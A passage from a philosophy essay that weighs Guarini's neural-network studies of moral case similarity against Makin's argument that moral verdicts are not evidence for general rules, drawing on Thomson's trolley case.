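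Guarini does not think this supports Dancy's position. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already doubted whether Dancy's particularism could explain how cases can be more or less similar. In the later network, features such as killing and revenge moved cases towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved them towards the permissible side. This orderly arrangement would be hard to explain if each case were an indivisible whole. He concludes that the network contains implicit *contributory standards*, which specify the side a feature counts towards but not how much it counts.

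How much killing counts against an act can vary a great deal. Planning makes a killing worse if the planner is a bank robber, but perhaps less bad if he is an officer working out how to keep a defensive war within the law. Guarini calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short enough to use as a premise in deciding what to do. A standard about killing can be surveyable even if nobody could list everything that makes killing more or less bad, as long as only a few things stop killing from counting against an act at all. If there are too many of those, a true principle about killing may still exist, but it would be too long to use as a guide.

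The experiment can't show whether, in real moral life, a feature that counts against one act can count in favour of another. Guarini's labels came from a view on which killing always counts against an act and escape from a burden always counts in favour, so a network that learned them well would probably show a constant direction for each feature. Small networks can also learn reversals like the one in Keeling's bomb example, so including cases of pleasure in cruelty would probably have produced a different arrangement. How close Jill's case is to the permissible ones also depends on the distance measure used. Guarini accepted that another measure might give different results, and knew of no research on which measure matches people's judgements of moral similarity.

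### Treating verdicts as evidence

Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, makes a different objection to the search for rules. He accepts that a rule might fit our verdicts very well, but denies that a good fit would give us any reason to trust the rule when it conflicts with one of them.

Makin's main example is a later paper by Thomson on the trolley problem. Most people think the bystander may switch the trolley. Thomson had come to believe that he may not, because switching it violates the principle that duties not to harm are much weightier than duties to help, which fits the other trolley verdicts. She suggested that most people get this case wrong because pulling a switch is so undramatic that they overlook that it kills someone. Makin asks why we should trust the principle over the common verdict, especially since Thomson admitted that she had no convincing account of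 where the principle comes from.

Makin thinks the mistake is to treat verdicts as evidence. Paw prints and an overturned bin are evidence that there is a raccoon in the house, but they aren't the reason *why* there is one. In ethics, he argues, we look for reasons why. If it would be wrong to tell Jones a story because it would hurt her feelings, her hurt feelings are what makes it wrong. A rule that merely fits our verdicts doesn't give us a reason of this kind. If "do whatever opens the most doors" happened to match nine tenths of our verdicts, nobody would give up the remaining tenth to satisfy the rule.

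Makin also compares moral theory with a general theory of jokes. Such a theory might summarise what we find funny, but if it classed a joke as hilarious and nobody laughed, we would conclude that the theory was wrong.

The example of the doors does show that a good fit isn't enough. It counts against relying on features like COMETH's "Late night", which may predict verdicts without explaining them. But the promise rule is different, because an emergency and a release are the reasons Anna would give if Ben asked her why she hadn't come. Comparing cases can help us find out which of the reasons people give affect the verdict, and we can then ask whether they are good reasons.

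Verdicts can also be evidence about the person who gives them. Suppose Anna has condemned a dozen friends for abandoning someone to earn money, then excuses herself the first time she does it. The mismatch is a good reason to suspect that self-interest has affected her latest verdict, though it doesn't explain why her act was wrong. She should look for a difference between her case and theirs, and reconsider if she finds none.

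Makin could accept much of this. He agrees that a general rule can sometimes correct a person, but thinks that once she sees the reason, the rule's fit with other verdicts no longer matters. The main disagreement is about cases like Thomson's bystander, where a rule conflicts with a strong verdict and nobody can find a further reason to settle the matter. Makin would keep the verdict. He prefers complicating the rule, as Frances Kamm does, to rejecting the verdict, as Thomson does, though complicating the rule risks the overfitting that worries Powers.

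He adds that our grandchildren will probably think us barbarous and reject any theory we build on our present verdicts. He takes this as a reason not to bother with the theory, but not as a reason to lose confidence in the verdicts. Yet if our grandchildren are right about even some of this, some verdicts we now feel sure of are mistaken, and a conflict with a rule may be the first sign that a particular verdict is wrong.
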